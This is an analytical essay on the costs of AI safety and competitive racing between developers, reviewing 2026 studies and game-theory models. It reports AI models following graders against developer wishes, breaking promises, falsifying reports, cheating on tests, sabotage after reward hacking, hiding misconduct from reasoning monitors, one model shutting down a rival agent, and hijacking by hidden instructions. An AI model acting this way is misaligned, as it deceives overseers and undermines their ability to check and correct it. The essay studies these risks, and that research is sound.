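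They still consider safety research extremely valuable. Their remedies are meant to reduce the gap between the developer's interests and everyone else's. A regulator could license releases, or developers could promise to give away profits above some very high level. In the example, a developer that had to give away half its gain would accept a risk of up to 5% instead of 10%, which narrows the valley but leaves most of it in place. Licensing could remove the valley if the regulator can tell a risk of 5% from one of 0.05%. They add that the same problem arises before release, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a system that could already be dangerous inside the company.

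### Why training can teach the wrong motive

The most capable models gain much of their skill through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (usually an automatic program) scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. A model can score well because it tries to do what its developers want, or because it tries to work out what the grader will score highly. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, both motives earn the same scores, so training cannot favour the better one.

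Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these motives apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set described how AI systems respond, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy then behaves as its own grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader. They used training rather than the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may take such a statement for a test.

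They first tried the method on three models, one trained to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please, although the user-pleasing model still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the work.

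| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the documents changed the odds of a broken promise about twofold for the early snapshot and about 68-fold for the late one. A task about falsifying regulatory reports showed a similar pattern. The team also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its choices between users, company leaders and European law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed on the other two, and the team does not know why.

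These snapshots had no safety training, so the experiment shows what such training has to overcome, not that any product behaves this way. It also shows how a test can mislead. When the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, the late snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time, and an observer who saw only those trials would have thought it fairly trustworthy.

The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published snapshots from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Perhaps Olmo 3 had too little reinforcement learning, or something about o3's training was unusual. Researchers outside the large companies can't easily find out, because few developers publish such snapshots.

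There is a theoretical reason to expect the effect to grow. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures during training make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. Suppose 10,000 training trials are split evenly among 10 types of task. A habit that helps with only one type can be useful in 1,000 trials. With 1,000 types, it can be useful in only 10. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 10,000 trials in both cases, so it can start out much rarer than the narrow habits and still overtake them. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety likewise makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. The variety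 required rises as a power of the initial rarity.

This could raise the safety tax, because varied training also makes a model useful for many jobs, and a developer that narrowed the training to avoid reward-seeking would lose performance. The usual remedy is to add tasks on which the grader's scores differ from the developers' judgment. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a model that correctly predicts the grader will score well on the new tasks too.

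Models that learn to cheat may also behave worse elsewhere, though studies disagree about how often. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes experiments at Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in real coding environments also engaged in sabotage and cooperated with malicious people. When AISI repeated the work on open models, the models reliably learned to cheat but showed the wider misbehaviour inconsistently. Three remedies worked at Anthropic: preventing the cheating, using varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, so that it did not learn to cheat against instructions. All three are practical, which is encouraging, but researchers judged their success by how the models behaved in tests.

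### What the companies' own models show

Training a model against bad behaviour can remove the evidence of that behaviour without stopping it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to catch misconduct. If training also grades this reasoning, a model may learn to stop mentioning its misconduct while continuing it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the exposure of its models' reasoning to grading. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the amount of exposure as "quite a lot" in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

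Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was attending to grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned it. Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and suppressing or strengthening its effect changed how the model behaved. Such findings are better evidence than a passed test because a model's internal activity is probably harder to disguise than its answers. But establishing what a model would do if no grader existed is much harder than detecting that it is attending to one.

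Outside reviewers have not found the companies' evidence sufficient. In May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. In August Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one of Anthropic's controlled experiments, several AI agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

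METR reviewed the new rating in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing material that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

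If models have a good safety record only because they are weak, that record helps little in estimating the safety tax for stronger models. It also becomes less reassuring as capabilities improve.

More encouraging figures come from the security company Gray Swan, which in December 2026 measured how often models cheat to get a better score. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists much higher rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This wide spread suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce such cheating if they try. Still, an agent that met 100 such opportunities to cheat a day would cheat about once a day at Astra's rate and four times at Fable's.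 The scores alone also cannot show whether the best models became less inclined to cheat or better at detecting when they were being checked.

Gray Swan also tried to hijack models with hidden instructions. It succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi is only about three months behind the best closed models in general ability, so a developer can evidently copy a leader's capabilities without also acquiring its safeguards.

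### What safety costs in performance today

Leike's cost figures for InstructGPT describe a model from 2022 and are out of date. More recently, OpenAI researchers added a small share of conversations rewarding traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests of deception, cheating, flattery and related problems. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating in other areas. The model resisted attempts to make it harmful but followed helpful instructions as well as before.

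So this training appears to have almost no direct downside, and the same breadth that favours reward-seeking can apparently spread good traits too. The experiment cannot show whether the model became more honest or more reward-seeking, because a model that had learned to recognise what graders of honesty look for would also improve on most tests of honesty. Repeating Højmark's experiment on a model trained in this way would help to distinguish the two.

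Safeguards and delays are currently the larger burdens. Amodei listed several in a reply to a critic, which thezvi reproduces in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate work, so much that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own permissiveness, and months of effort have not fixed the problem. Anthropic also had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not offer them generally until June, which Amodei says probably lost it much of a lead of several months. Amodei was defending the company's record and had reason to stress its sacrifices. Even so, four months is a long delay in a field where followers are only months behind, and its purpose was to protect against misuse by customers. Nobody has measured how much more it takes to build a reliably safe system, because nobody can yet show that they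 have built one.

### How difficult researchers think the problem is

The evidence from 2026 counts against the idea that capability training alone produces safe motives. It is less informative about how much extra work safety requires, since none of the models in these experiments could have caused a global catastrophe, and researchers still hold views that imply very different amounts of extra work.

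The optimists think that ordinary training, with the usual corrections, is nearly enough. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended a version of this view in *AI is easy to control* (2023), partly because developers can inspect and adjust everything inside an AI, which no parent or employer can do with a human mind. OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits fits this view well. The view implies a tax of a few per cent at most, which may be negative where customers prefer the safer model. The optimists' case would be much weaker if a fully trained commercial model that scored well on every test turned out to follow its supposed grader against its developers' wishes, as the late snapshot of o3 did. It would be weaker still if such behaviour increased from one generation of models to the next.

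Amodei expects the work to take special effort but to be manageable. In an essay discussed in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that "with the right choices" the risks can become very small. On this view the tax might be some tens of per cent, or several months for each generation of models, which a careful leader could sometimes use its lead to absorb. Gray Swan's results support this view, because the companies that put in more work seem to get better behaviour. Repeated corrections that hid a problem instead of solving it would count against it. So would blind trials in which one team plants a harmful disposition in a model and another team, using the best available methods, fails to find it. A tax that rose from one generation to the next would also count against it, even if every individual correction worked.

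Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's proposal makes sense only if making superintelligence safe is very hard but possible with much more time. Counting from 2026, reaching superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 would take 14 years instead of four, or 250% longer. Some of the extra years are for politics and for society to adapt, so the technical part is smaller. A method that needed few extra resources and kept working over several generations, in situations its inventors had not trained for, would suggest that this estimate is too high. If years of well-funded research left developers no better at predicting how a new model would behave, the estimate would be too low.

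Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no known method would make superintelligence safe, and that building it with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. If they are right, the safety tax is infinite until someone makes a fundamental discovery, because a developer cannot get a reliably safe system however much it spends. The best evidence against them would be a method that predicts from a model's internal activity how it will act in unfamiliar situations, and that keeps predicting correctly as models become much more capable and have reasons to defeat it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that success with weaker systems does not carry over to superintelligence, where the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again. Their view is therefore hard to refute before superintelligence is built, and the optimists'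 view is just as hard to prove, because both depend on how a system would behave once people could no longer correct it.

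## When competition makes developers cut safety

Competition can make a developer accept a risk it would refuse without rivals. How much safety it gives up depends on how much speed it gains, how close its nearest rival is, and how bad it thinks that rival's victory would be.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses only its level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0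 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much capability matters relative to that loss. If μ is 4, teams can differ by up to four points in capability, and precautions rarely decide the race. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat the strongest by skipping precautions that the strongest takes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes μ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. A high safety tax therefore corresponds to a low μ.

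Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the best team leads the second by Δ (delta). To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which gives it a chance of success just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. It therefore stays behind as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

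The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, it chooses 0.5 and accepts a 50% chance of disaster. The runner-up gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind and slightly less than 0.2 by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7 instead, the runner-up would get 0.28 by staying behind but nearly 0.4 by overtaking, so it would cut its own safety and win the race.

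When enmity is 1, the leader can spend exactly its lead on safety, like the developer in the earlier example that is 3 months ahead. When enmity is 0.5, it can spend twice its lead, because the runner-up would rather let a careful rival win than win with a much more dangerous system.

To find the overall risk, one averages over the leads that might occur. If two teams' capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, small leads are more common than large ones, and a lead of Δ has probability density 2(μ − Δ)/μ². Multiplying this by the risk at that lead, 1 − Δ/*e*, and integrating from 0 to *e* gives, when μ is at least *e*,

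risk of disaster = *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²).

The general formula that Armstrong and colleagues derived gives the same results for two teams and extends them to any number.

| μ/*e* | Two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| 2 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 23% | 45% | 65% |

More teams increase the risk because they shrink the leader's average lead. With *n* teams, the best team leads the second by μ/(*n* + 1) on average, which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. A smaller lead leaves less room to take safety precautions without being overtaken, even if none of the newcomers ever wins.

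The risk depends only on the ratio of μ to *e*, so halving what a team must give up to be fully safe has the same effect as halving enmity. With two teams and a starting ratio of 1, either change lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. But if the number of teams also grows from two to five, the risk returns to 67%. Safety research can therefore succeed without lowering the overall risk if the ability to build dangerous AI spreads at the same time.

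Enmity depends partly on who gets the winnings. Bova and colleagues add a promise to give away part of any enormous profits, an idea Guest and colleagues also suggest. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1 each promise half, and value donated money 80% as much as money they keep. A winner then gets 0.9 instead of 1, and a loser gets 0.4 instead of nothing. This lowers the effective enmity from 1 to 0.56 and the risk from 67% to 45%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.36, so both have reason to sign. They could make the promise binding only once every competitor has signed, so that none has to fear signing alone. Ensuring that the winner pays is harder, because a company that rich and powerful might be able to ignore the courts.

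The model assumes that every team knows how much risk it is taking, but no developer of advanced AI currently knows this. It also assumes that teams can see one another's capabilities, and the risk changes if they can't. Each team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot slow down when it sees a rival do so, although most proposals for cooperation rely on that kind of response.

### Racing and pacing over time

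In the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. A firm's capability grows at full speed if it races and stays constant if it pauses. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research and of society's preparations, advances on its own at a fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, both firms face a hazard rate λ (lambda), the chance per year of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can avoid the hazard by pacing, which means advancing exactly as fast as safety does.

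A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. When both race, each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β. Suppose that the firms are tied at the safety level, that each earns $1 billion a year, that they discount future profits at a yearly rate *r*, and that the hazard is constant. In billions of dollars, each firm's future profits are then worth

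1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) if both race, and 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace.

Pacing is better for both when λ is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β), the profit growth they give up by slowing down together.

For example, let α be 20% a year, β 10%, the discount rate 30% and *g* one half. (The rates are those in one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, divided by ten to read as yearly figures.) Pacing lowers each firm's yearly profit growth by half of 10%, or 5 percentage points. If the hazard is 9% a year, racing is worth $3.45 billion (1/0.29) and pacing $4 billion (1/0.25).

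Both firms would thus gain if both paced, but they may still race. A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if neither firm can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Two cutoffs determine which patterns are equilibria.

| Hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5–10% a year | Both racing and pacing |
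| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 10% a year | Pacing |

The upper cutoff is higher because slowing down alone costs a firm more than slowing down together with its rival. A firm that slows while its rival races gives up growth from its own capability, 10% a year in this example, and the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. If both slow, the rival's restraint offsets half of this loss for each firm. At a hazard of 9%, slowing down is worth the cost only if both firms do it.

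Slowing first may still be a reasonable gamble. Suppose the leader is a year ahead and safety has just reached the leader's level. If the leader races, its profits are worth $3.45 billion. If it slows to the speed of safety, the follower catches up after two years, and the leader's profits are worth $3.40 billion if the follower keeps racing or $3.70 billion if it starts to pace. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees more than about a 17% chance that the follower will pace after drawing level. A failed attempt costs little in this example because the leader still gets two safe years before the follower catches up.

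Delay makes cooperation harder. If two tied firms are already above the safety level, they have to pause and endure the hazard until safety catches up. With the example's numbers, each prefers pausing to racing only if the wait is less than about 15 months.

The two cutoffs also depend on the speed of safety research. They would fall to 1% and 2% a year if safety could advance at 90% of full speed, and rise to 9% and 18% if it could advance at only 10%. So when reliably safe AI is hard to develop, firms will pace only if they believe the hazard is much larger. These cutoffs are based only on the firms' own lost profits, so a firm that also cared about everyone else's losses would pace at a lower hazard.

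Below the lower cutoff, the firms simply prefer speed rather than facing a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. They would choose to race even if they could sign a binding agreement to pace, although society might lose enormously. Between the cutoffs, they are in something like a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds the same pattern when disaster risk is high relative to profits, with each firm wanting to stop if, and only if, its rival stops.

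### How much competition might speed up development

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies' progress from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule on how much compute goes to capability research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the risk is 4.1%.

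The 18 months and the 75% are starting assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so only the figures for the common rule are results. Those results depend heavily on how quickly safety knowledge accumulates during a delay. Gan chose a rate at which a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%, a figure that also comes from the scenario.

Companies in the model race because they are in a contest for commercial leadership and because each ignores the part of the risk that falls on its rivals. Removing the contest first eliminates over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second eliminates less, and the average of the two orders is 65%. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, so the two causes matter about equally. Gan also chose the strength of the contest to make the companies race as fast as the scenario assumes.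 The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not that it is that strong.

Safety rules without a speed limit reduce risk much less in this model. If every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, five times the starting assumption, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. If only one company holds back, that also lowers it far less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

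### What people do in an experimental race

Real people might be more cautious or more reckless than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of paid online participants act as rival companies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

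A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. The risk was proportionally lower for winners who had made fewer unsafe choices, and losers did not face it.

Two players who always chose safe development would each earn 59 units over nine rounds. The table compares this with two other ways to play and shows how often participants chose unsafe development from the second round on. The last column gives an evolutionary model's prediction, as reported in a later study of AI players. In that model, players copy whichever strategies earn more.

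| Highest risk | Each player's expected earnings if both are always unsafe | Expected earnings from one unsafe choice against an always-safe rival | Participants' unsafe choices | Predicted unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 109 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 27 | 103 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 7 | 99 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

The researchers predicted, before collecting data, that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, but they found no difference. People's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices either. The payoffs may partly explain why the higher risk had so little effect. A single unsafe step is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and it adds a risk of only 10% even in the most dangerous version, so one shortcut can be tempting even when playing unsafely throughout would be ruinous.

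Participants' choices were more closely related to their rival's behaviour. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. In a further analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance, so some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. The evidence for the claim in the study's title, that falling behind makes people take risks, is also fairly weak, because it depends on which other factors the analysis includes. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

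Only the winner could suffer a setback in this game, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone. The players were also not executives with a company at stake. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rivals react to each other than of how much risk a real developer would take.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with AI language models under the same payoffs and risk levels. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for humans. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of moves differed from those of humans. In games with three to five players, the share of unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with the number of players, although one might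 expect it to from the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

These percentages may be weak evidence of what the models value. Pham and colleagues tested in detail whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also shifted when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters. Simulations with language models are therefore a poor substitute for evidence on how companies behave. But they suggest that companies that let AI agents make such decisions could race more or less recklessly depending on the model.

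### Whether developers want to slow down

All this assumes that developers would prefer a slower race if their rivals slowed too. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, rejected this in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. He thinks too many developers either don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would be delighted to have a better chance of winning if Anthropic withdrew. He expects progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries left the industry. He compares the situation to meeting tigers in the wilderness, where a person who fights them isn't betraying a partner in a prisoner's dilemma.

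Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and acknowledges that he isn't neutral. His view also supports his employer's strategy, since it implies that a worried company loses little by competing. He would still like AI development to slow down, and he thinks that very low risk requires rules that bind everyone.

His thought experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also keep racing after one player withdrew. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves little even though all three would gain from a common rule. To tell whether the race is a coordination failure, we need to know what the others would do if a rule bound them all.

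The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the coordination view may have been truer around 2019–2021, when a few companies with worried leaders dominated the field. Karnofsky partly agreed, but thought a slowdown then would have been moderate and less useful, because people would have done little with the extra time. Wiblin also asked whether other leaders might be privately worried. Karnofsky doubted it, though he said he would be embarrassed if it turned out that they all were. He said he would be surprised if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people developing AI in China.

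Events in 2026 count partly against him. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, ask the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may be needed, but that a company slowing down alone would lose too much ground to its competitors. Amodei called for pacing again in September, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support.

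However, developers give up little by expressing public support. The July statement calls for the ability to slow down later, which a developer can endorse while racing now. Some critics also suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies from new competitors, so one of those companies might welcome it even without fearing a catastrophe. This evidence also doesn't show what Chinese developers want.

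Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, drew almost the opposite conclusion from Karnofsky's in April. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and they are rich, powerful and unusually good at getting difficult things done. Grace asks what would stop them, if they decided together to pause, from winning over the other people they need and working out how to police the deal. Grace counts China's leader among those people, but sees no reason to assume he would refuse to talk or would ignore his country's safety.

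The argument usefully challenges the assumption that the race is inevitable, but it understates how much the executives' power depends on racing. Investors who put in billions of dollars expecting rapid progress might replace a chief executive who stopped. An agreement among the four would also be short-lived without China, whose best models are only months behind.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The accord fits both Grace's view that the leaders can reach a deal when they want one and Karnofsky's suspicion that some of them don't want to slow down.

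Some developers may race because they don't trust their rivals to pace, and others because they think the hazard is low. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that puts the hazard at 9% a year will pace if it trusts its rival to do the same. A firm that puts it at 3% values joint racing at $4.35 billion and joint pacing at $4 billion, so reassurance about its rival won't persuade it to pace. It would pace only if it faced a penalty for racing worth more than $350 million or saw evidence that the hazard is above 5%.

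## When openness between developers helps and when it hurts

A company that races because it distrusts its rivals needs to see what they are doing, and one that races because it thinks the hazard is low needs evidence of danger, but neither needs its rivals' source code.

Developers can disclose four kinds of information. They can reveal their capabilities, for example how well their unreleased models score on tests. They can publish methods, meaning the code, model designs and training recipes that would let someone else build a similar system. They can share safety knowledge, including test results, failures and techniques for preventing them. They can also let others monitor their current activities, such as which training runs are under way. Race models that seem to conflict on openness mostly deal with different kinds of information.

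### Knowing how capable a rival is

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, *e*. When there are two teams and each knows only its own capability, *x*, a team chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), capped at 1. Weak teams then take the least care, because a shortcut improves any team's chance of winning, but the added danger affects the team only if it wins, which a weak team seldom does.

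Suppose capabilities can lie anywhere from 0 to 2, enmity is 1, and the two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.95, and the risk of disaster is 5%. If both know the gap is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk is 90%. But if the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, knowing the gap lowers the risk from 55% to 20%.

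The table averages over all the capabilities two teams might have. As before, μ is the highest possible capability, and a low μ corresponds to a high safety tax.

| Enmity | μ | Risk if teams know no capabilities, even their own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
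| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

When μ is high, teams that know only their own capability are dangerous only if both are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². If they also know each other's capability, they are dangerous whenever they are close, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. Publishing capabilities therefore does most harm when precautions slow a team down very little and the race would otherwise have been fairly safe. But at an enmity of 0.5, publishing them reduces the risk if μ is below about 1.7.

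Complete ignorance is always the safest case, because no team can tell whether a shortcut would make a difference. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that can compare their models on public benchmarks can no longer realistically stay this ignorant.

In this model the team with even a slightly higher score always wins, so the smallest shortcut can decide a race between equals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If a state's score is ahead of its rival's by *d*, its chance of winning is

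1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 2 and an 88% chance if *m* is 20.

Two equally capable states that know they are equal will each choose a safety level of 2/(*m* × *e*), capped at 1. At an enmity of 1, they take full precautions if *m* is 2 or less, accept a 50% risk if *m* is 4, and a 90% risk if *m* is 20. So when luck matters a lot (low *m*), finding out that a rival is close does little harm, and finding out that it is far away can still make the race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races.

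They expect a race to be decisive if the new technology is an improved version of an existing one, and less so if researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. If AI progress comes mainly from larger training runs, published rankings could be quite dangerous. If it depends on unexpected inventions, rankings are more likely to help. Developers can also end up in a race they would have avoided if they had known more about their rivals. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

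### Seeing what a rival is doing now

Pacing depends on how soon each side can see what the other is doing. Models in which each side chooses its safety level only once leave this out.

Fudenberg and Koh extend their model of racing and pacing to companies whose new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, the lag *L*, until deployment. Each company paces until it sees that its rival has stopped pacing, then races. A company that cheats can therefore develop at full speed for the whole lag before its rival responds, which puts it ahead by *L* × (1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. If *g* is one half, a lag of a year gives the cheater a lead worth six months of development at full speed. Both companies then race at the same speed, so the cheater keeps its lead and earns higher profits until a disaster happens.

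With the figures used earlier (profits grow by 20% a year from a company's own progress and shrink by 10% from its rival's, and the discount rate is 30%), pacing is worth $4 billion to each company. At a constant hazard λ, cheating is worth, in billions of dollars,

(1 − exp(−(0.15 + λ)*L*))/(0.15 + λ) + exp(−(0.15 + λ)*L*)/(0.2 + λ).

Cheating is worth what the cheater earns while its rival still paces, plus what it earns after the rival starts to race. Both amounts are counted from the day the cheater first uses its secret progress. Pacing can last as long as the total is no more than $4 billion.

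| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

A shorter lag thus matters most when companies think the hazard is only just high enough to justify pacing. In this example, a lag of four months, like Anthropic's with its Mythos-class models, would prevent pacing only if the hazard were between 5% and about 5.4%. But if profits, discounting and hazard all ran at ten times these rates, the tolerable lag of 10.5 months in the table would shrink to about one month. A lag that is harmless today could therefore be too long once AI does much of the research.

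In the model, a hidden system also poses no danger until its developer deploys it. That assumption is doubtful for systems that do research inside the company. Such systems could be dangerous before deployment, which gives outsiders another reason to want to see them early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to on-site evaluators. But visibility alone does not guarantee restraint, because joint racing remains an equilibrium in this version of the model whatever the lag.

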